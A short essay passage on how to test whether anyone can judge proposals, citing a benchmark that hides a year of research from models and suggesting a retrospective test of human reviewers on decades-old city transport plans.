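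Some of the missing answers become known with time. *IdeaTaste* hides a year of research from the models and then compares their proposals with it. Researchers could run a similar test on human reviewers by giving them transport plans that cities considered thirty years ago, with the names removed, and asking them to predict what each one did. Records now show many of the results, which nobody knew when the cities voted. But people wrote those plans, so the test wouldn't show whether anyone can judge a plan that only an AI could have found.
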